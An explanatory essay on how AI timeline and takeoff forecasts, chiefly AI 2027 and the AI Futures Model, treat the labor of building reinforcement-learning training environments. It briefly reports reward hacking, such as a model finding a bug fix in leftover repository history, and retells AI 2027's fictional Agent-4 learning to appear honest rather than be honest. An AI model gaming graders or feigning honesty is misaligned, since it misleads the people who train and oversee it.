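# How AI timeline and takeoff models treat the work of building training environments

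## What is environment-building labor, and what do timeline and takeoff models calculate?

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of an AI company's programming. Takeoff models estimate how long it takes to get from such a milestone to superintelligence. Both describe AI progress as something companies produce from inputs, chiefly computing power and research work. In recent years companies have come to rely on another input, large collections of practice tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is adjusted according to its score. Engineers and subject experts build much of this material from scratch. Environment-building labor is the work, human or AI, of designing, coding, grading and checking it. Both kinds of model depend on an assumption about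 this work, stated or not, because AI may take it over earlier or later than the rest of AI research.

### One task, from prompt to weight update

A "training environment" here means the whole package of setting, permitted actions, tasks and grader, although usage in the industry varies and some builders count the task separately. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 practitioners for the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026, describe a task in which a model has to fix a software bug. The task starts from a git repository (a project's code and its change history) at a point where some of the project's tests fail. The model receives a prompt to fix the bug, and it can read files, edit them and run commands in an operating system with the usual tools. Afterwards, a grader runs the tests and returns a score, say 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. In other tasks, the grader may be a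 second language model that marks the attempt against a rubric.

The training algorithm then uses the score to update the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compare many attempts at the same task. Ignoring a rescaling step, each attempt gets its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.0625, so each success gets about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. The update then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

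### The labor behind one environment

Building a coding task starts with finding a bug to fix. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, trace the process through SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks taken from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for a project's approval. A usable pull request resolves a clearly described problem, has been accepted by the project, and adds or changes tests. Of about 450,000 candidates, 21,336 passed all the filters, or fewer than one in twenty.

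The builder then creates the setting by installing the right version of the programming language and of every supporting library in a container, an isolated bundle of software that behaves the same way on any machine. SWE-rebench uses a language model to write the installation instructions. The project's own tests serve as the grader, but the builder must check that at least one test fails before the known fix, that the failing tests pass after it, and that the fix breaks nothing that worked before. Most other fields have no ready-made tests. In those fields, as Kourabi and Patel describe, software engineers build the environment while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt.

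A grader that accepts the right answer may also accept a wrong one. Practitioners call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. In the repository example, the model might look up the solution online or find it in later changes that the builder forgot to remove from the project's history. One founder of an environment company said that checking for such loopholes takes "many many iterations."

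Builders also have to adjust the difficulty of tasks, because of the GRPO arithmetic. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so a second person may have to check it by solving it without seeing the answer. A company might also discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time, so tasks stop being useful as models improve. The settings last longer. Kourabi and Patel report that companies buy replicas of websites once and reuse them for later models. For forecasters, this means some of the labor recurs with each gain in capability, and faster progress would use up tasks faster.

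Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee quoted about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training, so a $2,000 task costs nearly as much to build as to use. Total spending on environments is still far below spending on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 at around $19 billion.

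Quality control seems to limit output more than money does. The interviewees said that finding experts was manageable, but supervising them and checking their work was hard, including making sure that contractors were not handing the job to a language model. One founder said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality held back the company's revenue. The group was small, half of them answered by text or email, and sellers of environments have a commercial reason to stress how hard quality is to achieve. Researchers at younger AI developers, who buy environments, gave similar accounts of prices, reward hacking and quality control, which makes the testimony more credible. But it is dated, and Barber and Denain expected the situation to be quite different within a year.

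### From inputs to a date

In most of the forecasts, a company's computing power and research effort together raise a quantity called effective compute. The forecaster decides how much effective compute a milestone requires, then projects the growth of both inputs to estimate the date when the company will reach it.

Software efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given capability than it needed at some reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as software, alongside better algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company triples its training compute, and better software cuts the compute needed for the same result to a third, its effective compute grows ninefold.

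Research raises software efficiency, but usually with diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed for innovation in general:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, Ȧ is how much it improves per unit of time, and L is research labor. The exponent λ determines how much extra labor adds, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If λ and β both equal 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve, so the company must double its research labor to keep the growth rate constant. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration is close to this case, with efficiency and research inputs both tripling every year.

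AI enters the formula by adding to research effort. If better AI raises that effort fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns (β), progress accelerates without more people or chips. If it does not, the boost fades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, acknowledged in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its earlier timelines model had not properly counted diminishing returns. In that earlier model, a lasting doubling of research speed would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency.

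Effective compute alone does not show what an AI can do. Even its definition requires a measure of capability, as AI Futures Project pointed out in August 2026, because identifying "the same result with less compute" requires a way to tell that two results are the same. One common yardstick is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a stated reliability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the 50 percent horizon comes from fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time, and finding where the curve crosses one half. METR, which runs these tests, put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual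 computer use than for software work (METR, 2026).

The other relevant measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. AI Futures Project now prefers it. The simplest way to turn it into a date uses three estimates that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, made in August 2026. He estimated that uplift stood at 2x, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift of 20x would correspond to the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The starting value of 2x is probably the least certain of the three estimates, because the evidence Kokotajlo weighed ranged from a METR study with 1.04x at its low end to a survey of Anthropic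 staff averaging 4x.

That calculation has no separate terms for compute, researchers or training environments. Any effect they have is included in the five-month doubling time. The fuller models give some of these inputs their own equations, and their treatment of environment-building depends on which inputs they model separately.

### Own term, measured trend, or omission

A modeler can give an input its own term, as Cunningham and colleagues do for data. In their framework, data combines with software efficiency and training compute to produce capability. They first hold the amount of data constant, so that a shortage can weaken the effect of better algorithms. In a later version, data grows with economic output. More capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more data, which raises capability again. No equation has AI building environments directly, although the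 authors say in their discussion that it could help design future ones. The effect of a separate term also depends on who or what does the work behind it. If humans do all of it, the term can become a bottleneck while the other inputs grow faster, but if AI can do it, there is a second feedback loop.

A separate term is hard to quantify. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, let alone of how capability responds to it. A single quantity may also be too coarse. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes more data of a familiar kind, better data for the same skills, and data for skills missing from the collection. Ten thousand more coding tasks of the usual difficulty would add data of the first kind but might add none of the third. AI may also become good at producing the three kinds at different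 times.

A model can avoid estimating environment-building labor separately by including its effects in a measured trend. Researchers usually calculate software efficiency as the part of the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, so gains from better environments are counted as algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Model takes this approach and implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. This is a modest assumption as long as people do all the research. Once AI speeds up the research, it implies that environment-building speeds up by the same factor. That may overstate the speedup if quality checks still wait for human experts, or understate it if AI learns to build tasks sooner than it learns to find new algorithms.

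A model can also omit an input altogether. AI 2027's timelines model treated labor as the only input to software progress and left out experiment compute, the computing power that a company spends on research trials. When AI Futures Project added it, the median date moved about one year later for the superhuman coder, an AI that does all of a company's coding as well as its best engineer, but far faster and cheaper. A model that omits environment-building likewise cannot account for slower progress if that work lags, or for any change when AI begins to do it.

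An invented case shows how far the treatments can diverge. Suppose that algorithm research and environment-building each supply half of the yearly gain in capability at fixed compute. AI first doubles the pace of algorithm research, and later doubles the pace of environment-building too. With today's actual rate of progress set at 1, and diminishing returns set aside, the models give these rates:

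| Treatment of environment-building | Before AI helps | AI speeds up algorithm research | AI speeds up environment-building too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own term, open to AI labor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Folded into the measured trend | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Left out, past contribution missing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the work were reserved for humans, the top row would stay at 1.5. The bottom row describes a model whose growth rate comes from a measurement that misses the gains from environments. This is a real possibility, since Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture improvements made after a model's initial training on text. If the modeler instead fits the rate to progress that environments helped produce, omitting the work gives the same numbers as folding it in.

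The 1.5 in the top row depends on the assumption that the two contributions add together. If new algorithms helped little without new tasks to train on, the rate would stay close to 1.0 until environment-building sped up too.

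## How do the AI 2027 scenario and its forecasts supply training tasks?

AI 2027, released in April 2025, consists of a story and a set of supplementary forecasts with the numerical estimates behind the story's dates. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, until it reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the author notes that Manuel, a reader, copied to the Effective Altruism Forum. Several passages in the story are about training tasks, but in the forecasts these tasks appear mostly in footnotes and in the reasons for an estimate.

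### Where OpenBrain gets its training material

By late 2025, OpenBrain has environments that teach its model Agent-1 to write code and browse the web. OpenBrain also fixes specific weaknesses, for example by generating practice data in obscure programming languages or designing a curriculum for using Slack. AI 2027 does not describe who builds any of this.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on three kinds of material in January 2027. The first is synthetic data, which models generate and OpenBrain scores and filters. The second is recordings of human workers solving long tasks. These cost about $4 billion a year, based on a footnote's assumption of about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. The third is an "ever-expanding suite of diverse difficult tasks," including video games, coding challenges and research problems, on which Agent-2 practices almost continuously. A model can imitate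 a recording, but the recording does not score the model's own attempts, so the $4 billion buys demonstrations rather than environments. AI 2027 includes no cost or workforce figures for the suite of tasks.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over much of the work of supplying training tasks in March 2027. Copies of Agent-2 in three data centers produce synthetic data, while two more data centers update the model's weights. OpenBrain also improves a training method in which a model uses extra computing power on a problem, keeps its best answers, and then learns to reach them with less computing power. This method had worked for mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and the models can now judge more subjective work too.

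In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-3, a superhuman coder, to "quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as research taste and coordinating large groups. An older environment gave the model some chips and instructions for experiments, and graded it as if it were a machine learning engineer. A new one gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and scores them by how impressive their progress is.

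AI 2027 explains that research taste was hard to train because feedback takes longer and data is scarcer. Abundant coding labor helps with the software side of that shortage, but someone still has to decide what counts as impressive research and make sure that a model cannot fake it. In the scenario, AI does this too. In September, copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4's attempts, and Agent-4 is trained on those grades. The grading is unreliable outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, so Agent-4 learns to appear honest rather than to be honest. Its research ability still rises on schedule, although weak graders slow down people who build real training environments.

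*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates part of this effort. Dean assigns 20 percent of the leading company's computing power to synthetic data from 2024 to 2026, 27 percent in early 2027 and 22 percent at the end of that year. Because the company's total computing power grows quickly, the amount used for synthetic data rises from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 3.3 million. He projects a compute bill of $100 billion for 2027, so the synthetic data would cost over $20 billion, more than five times as much as the human recordings. The budget has no line for building environments, and the AI labor for it would presumably come out of the 6 percent that Dean sets aside for running AI researchers. He calls these shares a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

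### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder. By its definition, a company has one when it can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Neither of the paper's two forecasting methods has a variable for training data.

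The simpler method extends METR's time horizon trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Their estimate is a compromise between the doubling time of about 7 months over 2019–2025 and faster recent trends based on fewer data points.

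Jurkovic and Lifland disagree widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median is 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's is 10 years. Lifland thinks handling six-month projects in a real company would be enough, but he raises the figure because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work. He guesses that the most important of these is poor feedback.

Getting from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is six years, before any speedup from AI research assistance. Lifland gives a 45 percent probability to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before and the total falls to about three years. He gives 10 percent to a slowing trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer and the total rises to about thirteen and a half years.

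Training tasks come up only in the reasons for these curves. Lifland and Jurkovic mention that companies have been scaling up training for agents, which may explain why the trend has sped up since 2024. As a reason it could slow, they suggest in a footnote that each longer horizon might require "large amounts of training on tasks of that horizon." This is close to an environment-building bottleneck, since a month-long task should take much longer to write, solve and check than an hour-long one. The 10 percent covers this possibility and every other reason for a slowdown, and they do not estimate how much labor longer tasks would need.

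In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods in response to criticism. His median for the time horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved the median by 13 months. He also changed his assumptions about when the trend may start to accelerate, software's share of progress, and the growth of compute and the research workforce, but none of the changes concerned data.

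### The gaps after the benchmark

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks such as writing training scripts and speeding up code. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of its seven tasks and estimate when AI will reach roughly the best human score on them. They then list what such an AI still could not do in a real company. For each gap, they define a milestone and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to reach it. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates, which appear below as a combined figure.

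| Gap (median, in months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization in a company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

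Supplied feedback means tests or a scoring function that an AI can consult while it works. To cross this gap, an AI has to complete a large software project from a vague description, without unit tests. Such work is also harder to train for, because a company has no ready-made grader. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether practice on easily graded tasks carries over to vague ones.

Lifland thinks skill at projects with feedback mostly carries over to work without it, because an AI that can finish a long project with feedback has probably faced many vague subtasks along the way. But he adds that he and others have repeatedly been surprised by quick progress on easily graded benchmarks that brought less practical benefit than they expected. To estimate the delay from losing feedback, he starts with best-of-K, a technique that runs several attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one.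 He guesses that losing it would set progress back 1 to 18 months. He scales this up because losing best-of-K is only part of losing feedback, then down because reaching the earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. His 80 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

Jurkovic's reasoning depends even more on carryover from earlier progress. He puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expects that progress to close about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. His median is lower still, at 3 months, because he thinks reinforcement learning on easily graded tasks may generalize well.

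FutureSearch's forecasters are more skeptical that AI will learn general planning without readily available feedback. They note that in the RE-Bench study, AI agents called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting an initial solution and checking the score again. This is good evidence that the agents of the time relied on feedback, but it doesn't show how long it would take to train them to work without it. If skills learned with ready feedback carry over poorly to tasks without it, a company would have to build vague tasks with trustworthy graders, and none of the forecasters estimates how long that would take.

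Specialization means doing the exact projects that AI companies work on, which may require training on a company's own code and tools. Jurkovic allows less than two weeks for it because he thinks a generally capable model is easy to adapt to one company, and that AI will probably be best at AI research work anyway. Lifland estimates 1.7 months, saying that specialization feels a little harder than handling several projects at once. FutureSearch expects the earlier milestones to have made this one easy. All three estimates leave little time for building new tasks.

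The supply of training data is also a possible obstacle to the large codebases milestone, which involves changing more than 20,000 lines of code in files that total over 500,000 lines. FutureSearch's forecasters say that if AI needs synthetic data to learn this, generating it at such complexity "could be a huge challenge." This is one of several reasons why their estimate is 11 months and Lifland's is 3.

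### One speedup for all the work

The gaps add up to a stretch of progress measured at the 2024 pace. The simulation then shortens it, because AI speeds up research along the way. In the April version, the speed of algorithmic progress rises smoothly as AI crosses the gaps:

v(p) = v₀ · (v₁ / v₀)^p

Here p is the fraction of the gap that AI has crossed. The starting speed v₀ is about 1.2 times the 2024 speed. Lifland's median for v₁, the speed once a superhuman coder exists, is 8.5. Algorithms account for half of progress and compute for the other half, so the overall speed is (1 + v) / 2. Halfway across the gap, v is about 3.2 and the overall speed is about 2.1, so six months' worth of progress takes just under three months.

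The calculation applies this speed to everything in the gaps, including any work on writing tasks and testing graders. Lifland and Jurkovic halve compute growth from 2029 if no superhuman coder has arrived, and they slow the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028, but they set no such limit on training tasks. The May revision changed how research effort turns into progress but kept a single AI multiplier. AI Futures Project has since become less optimistic about speedups before full coding automation, which is a major reason its successor model puts that milestone about 3 to 5 years later.

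### When missing environments are the obstacle

Environment-building has a more definite place in the forecast of what follows the superhuman coder. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from the scenario's date for that coder, March 2027, and hold training compute fixed. Like Epoch AI, they count data as part of software. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researcher, works faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies.

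AI 2027's forecasts give a 55 percent probability that the coder falls short because its environments did not teach the necessary skills. A company would then have to build new ones, in which the AI might replicate a paper, predict an experiment's result before running it, or use information from six months ago to guess which research directions have since succeeded. There is a 25 percent probability that the bottleneck is "the design, construction, & testing of the new training environments," which would take human engineers about two years. The other 30 percent covers the case where training in the new environments also takes far more compute, so the company has to make its software more efficient first.

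Kokotajlo and Lifland then ask how long the same work would take with AI help. They estimate that AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 5 at the superhuman coder and 25 at the superhuman researcher, and that this multiplier grows exponentially in between. If humans alone would need T years, the total time is the integral of T / (5 · 5^p) from p = 0 to p = 1, where p is the fraction of the work completed. This comes to almost exactly T / 10, which gives the last column of the table.

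| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Humans only | With the AI multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| New environments | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 2.4 months (1.2 to 4.8) |
| New environments that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months (2.4 to 18) |
| A scientific obstacle | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months (2.4 to 18) |

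The forecast has AI take over environment-building and finish two years of it in about ten weeks. The estimate behind that speed is about running experiments rather than building environments. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the starting multiplier of 5 by asking how fast, cheap coders would help researchers get more out of limited experiment compute. The coders would let a company concentrate its chips on the most important project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs early and test more variables at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland also mention cheaper and richer training environments as a benefit not included in their list.

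The forecast's fivefold speedup could be too low or too high for environment-building. The forecast assumes that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. If coding made up 80 percent of environment-building and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go 4.8 times as fast, close to the forecast's figure. If coding made up only half, the job would go about twice as fast. For it to go 25 times as fast, the share left to people would have to fall to about 3 percent. A 25-fold speedup is therefore plausible only if AI also takes over the grading and quality control.

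Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the lack of a correct answer to grade research against could be "a huge conceptual blocker." They respond that many coding tasks have the same problem, such as writing secure code that captures what a scientist wanted, and they assume the company has already solved it for those tasks. The same solution might work for research with some adjustment. If it doesn't, they treat the problem as a scientific obstacle, with a longer timescale but the same multiplier.

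For the milestones beyond the superhuman researcher, the AI 2027 forecasts assume that each doubling of total research effort improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor, instead of listing what might be missing. Any environment-building is therefore part of that effort.

### Can data-hungry AI carry the story?

Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. A reader of the scenario objected that it has AI research accelerate dramatically before this changes. The reader argued that in such a world people would stay valuable for unfamiliar, one-off problems, and companies would have to record more and more of daily life to get enough training data.

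Kokotajlo replied that this would follow only if AI remained less data-efficient than humans for a long time. In the story, AI starts 2027 about as data-efficient as it was in 2025 and surpasses humans by roughly the end of the year. The reader then said the disagreement was about whether AI agents that still need huge amounts of data could design successors that do not, and was inclined to think they could not.

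The reply addresses the long-run consequences but assumes the breakthrough that the reader doubts. Until that breakthrough, OpenBrain has to teach its models research taste with synthetic data, recordings and AI-built environments. The takeoff forecast does allow for the objection, since one of its examples of a scientific obstacle is that research may require data-efficient learning, which better environments might not provide. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take people years rather than decades to solve, and cite the decade of progress from AlphaGo, which mastered Go, to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero.

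Human scientists would help data-hungry agents find the solution. When the superhuman coder arrives, humans still choose most of the experiments and AI carries them out, so a fivefold speedup does not require AI to have excellent research taste. Raising the multiplier from 5 to 25 does require it, and research taste is the skill for which OpenBrain has the least data. If the multiplier stayed at 5, a scientific obstacle that would take human researchers five years to overcome would take one year instead of six months.

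## Where do training environments enter the AI Futures Model?

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, merged AI 2027's separate timelines and takeoff forecasts into one simulation. It follows a leading AI company as AI takes over coding and then research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The same equations apply throughout, with terms for human coders, AI coders, experiment compute, training compute and research taste, but none for training environments.

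Better environments still count toward the model's result. Eli Lifland, its first author, said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the model's software term covers more efficient data as well as more efficient algorithms.

### From coders to experiments

The model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks, from easy to hard. AI can do a task once effective compute passes that task's threshold. The labor available for task i is

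G_i = L_i + η_i · C_i

Here L_i is the human labor on the task, C_i is the compute that runs AI coders on it, and η_i is how much labor each unit of that compute provides. Below the threshold η_i is zero, and above it η_i grows as a power of effective compute. The model assigns people and compute to tasks in the most productive way, then combines all the tasks into total coding labor:

L_C = (∫ G_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

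The negative exponent makes the tasks poor substitutes for one another, so extra labor on one does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI could do half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and all the human coders moved to the other half, total coding labor, L_C, would rise about 2.8-fold. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns, so the model raises L_C to a power of about 0.5, which reduces the gain to about 1.7-fold.

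Coding labor then combines with experiment compute to produce experiments:

X = (α · K^r + (1 − α) · J^r)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.155

X is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, J is coding labor adjusted for diminishing returns, and α sets the weight of compute. Because r is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits X even if coding labor is unlimited. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the limit was a speedup of about 15x. The 90 percent interval is very wide, from 2x to about 200x.

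### From experiments to capability

Research taste, T, determines how much the company learns from its experiments. Total research effort is T · X, so doubling taste raises it as much as doubling the number of experiments. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses. The company's overall taste is an average, so it rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster as it replaces stronger ones.

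Research effort, R, raises software efficiency, S, through the Jones formula:

Ṡ = R · S^(1−β)

Solving this equation shows that S^β is proportional to the company's accumulated research effort, which the authors call its research stock. Raising efficiency tenfold therefore requires multiplying the stock by 10^β. If β were 0.5, ten times the stock would give a hundred times the efficiency. To estimate β, the authors start the simulation in the early 2010s and fit it to past progress.

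Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. More effective compute lets AI do more coding tasks and improves its research taste, which raises research effort again. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires.

### Where environment-building would belong

Some of the work of building environments is ordinary programming, such as installing software, writing tests or copying a website, and fits among the model's coding tasks. These tasks substitute poorly for one another, so if checking graders were one of the hardest, a shortage of people to do it would limit total coding labor.

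The model also fits environment building poorly in other ways. It lets human coders move freely to whichever tasks AI cannot yet do, but a programmer cannot take over from a doctor who writes the scoring rules for medical tasks. Many environment builders work for outside vendors, while the model's labor input counts the AI company's own staff. The Automated Coder replaces that company's programmers, so it could arrive while training still depends on outside experts.

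The model also assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 105 percent, so it passes 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute. Thomas Kwa dropped this assumption in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. In Kwa's version, people always do some of the work, though their share keeps shrinking. If AI does a fraction f of the work, labor output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). His model has no data term either, but under this formula, if human checks on environments always took 5 percent of research labor, AI could multiply that labor at most 20-fold.

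A separate environment term would fit best at the step where research effort raises software efficiency. New algorithms and new environments would both contribute there, and the environments would have their own supply of human and AI labor. Experiment compute already has a similar role one step earlier, where it has its own supply and coders cannot fully replace it.

Environments also matter for research taste. AI 2027's takeoff forecast gave a 55 percent probability that a company would need new environments to teach it. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves with effective compute, at a rate the authors estimated from how quickly AI had crossed the human range on other metrics. Fields with metrics already have some way to score performance, which research taste mostly lacks. If graders are the hard part of building an environment, this estimate may be too optimistic.

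### What proportional data progress implies

Lifland lists the assumption that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress among his reasons for adjusting the model's output. He guesses that modeling data would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data, and this is one reason his forecast is later than the model's.

The assumption can be illustrated by writing software efficiency as S = A · D, where A is the contribution from algorithms and D is the contribution from data. The model has no equation for D. If D's growth rate is always a fixed multiple of A's, anything that speeds up one speeds up the other by the same factor. For example, if efficiency triples every year and data supplies a third of that growth in logarithmic terms, algorithms improve 2.08-fold a year and data 1.44-fold. If AI then doubles the rate of progress, efficiency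 grows ninefold a year, with algorithms improving 4.33-fold and data 2.08-fold. Data therefore improves faster even if AI does nothing to help build it.

The result changes if environments are a required second input that takes its own labor to produce. The simplest formula for combining two inputs is Cobb–Douglas, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. METR (2026) used it to estimate how much faster researchers work when AI speeds up only their coding. If they spend half their time on coding and AI makes it eight times as fast, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

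The same arithmetic works for algorithm research and environment-building. In the invented cases below, AI makes research four times as fast, both inputs have equal weight, and the rate of progress before AI's help is 1. The third row uses −2, the exponent that the AI Futures Model applies to coding tasks.

| How environments enter | Environment-building unchanged | Twice as fast | Eight times as fast |
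|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to algorithmic progress | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second input, Cobb–Douglas | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Second input, hard to replace | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Second input, strictly required | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The rate stays at 4 across the top row because the model has no variable for the speed of environment-building. When environment-building lags, faster research widens the gap between this row and the others. For example, if AI made research 16 times as fast and environment-building stayed at the same speed, the model's rate would rise to 16, while the rate in the third row would remain about 1.4.

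The table assumes a steady flow of environments. A company can also have a reserve of tasks, which cannot run out under the proportionality assumption. Suppose a company has 6,000 unused tasks, people build another 1,000 a month, and training uses 1,000 a month. AI then makes research four times as fast, and each step of progress needs as many tasks as before. Training now uses 4,000 tasks a month, so the reserve is gone in two months and progress falls back to its old rate. In the first year after the speedup, the company makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old rate, compared with 48 months under the proportionality assumption.

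The difference arises partly because a company keeps what it has learned, so the AI Futures Model's research stock only grows, whereas a stock of training tasks becomes less useful as AIs improve.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

The first revision changed the model's inputs but did not add a data term. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new METR results. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

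The August revision addressed the disagreement over which time horizon full coding automation requires and how strongly the trend will accelerate. Kwa found that the parameter for acceleration could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that the milestone requires. They call all three methods anchors.

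They give the most weight to coding uplift. In this version, the forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model uses these to estimate how difficult the remaining coding tasks are, then calculates when AI could do all of them.

The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, with median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder.

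The revision also simulates the leading model's training run. Previously, a better algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it. Now the company has to train a model with the algorithm first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The revision adds only the delay for training and not a supply of tasks, although a training run would be a natural place to include one because reinforcement learning can't proceed without tasks. Lifland repeats his caveat about data in the same words as in December.

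Brendan Halstead, the third author, thinks real research has more stages that must happen in sequence than the model includes. He therefore gives a 25 percent chance that such delays would make it take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Building and checking new environments could be one of those stages, although he does not name it.

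### Would the anchors register a shortage?

A shortage of long coding tasks for training should slow the growth of time horizons, but METR might not be able to measure the slowdown. METR has to build and check its own test tasks and find people to complete them, and Kokotajlo noted in December that this becomes exponentially more expensive as tasks get longer. The cost of long tasks could therefore limit METR's measurements at about the same point as it begins to limit companies' training. Lifland already described METR's set of tasks as "basically saturated" on the podcast. Because METR's main trend covers software work, time horizons also provide little evidence about shortages in other fields.

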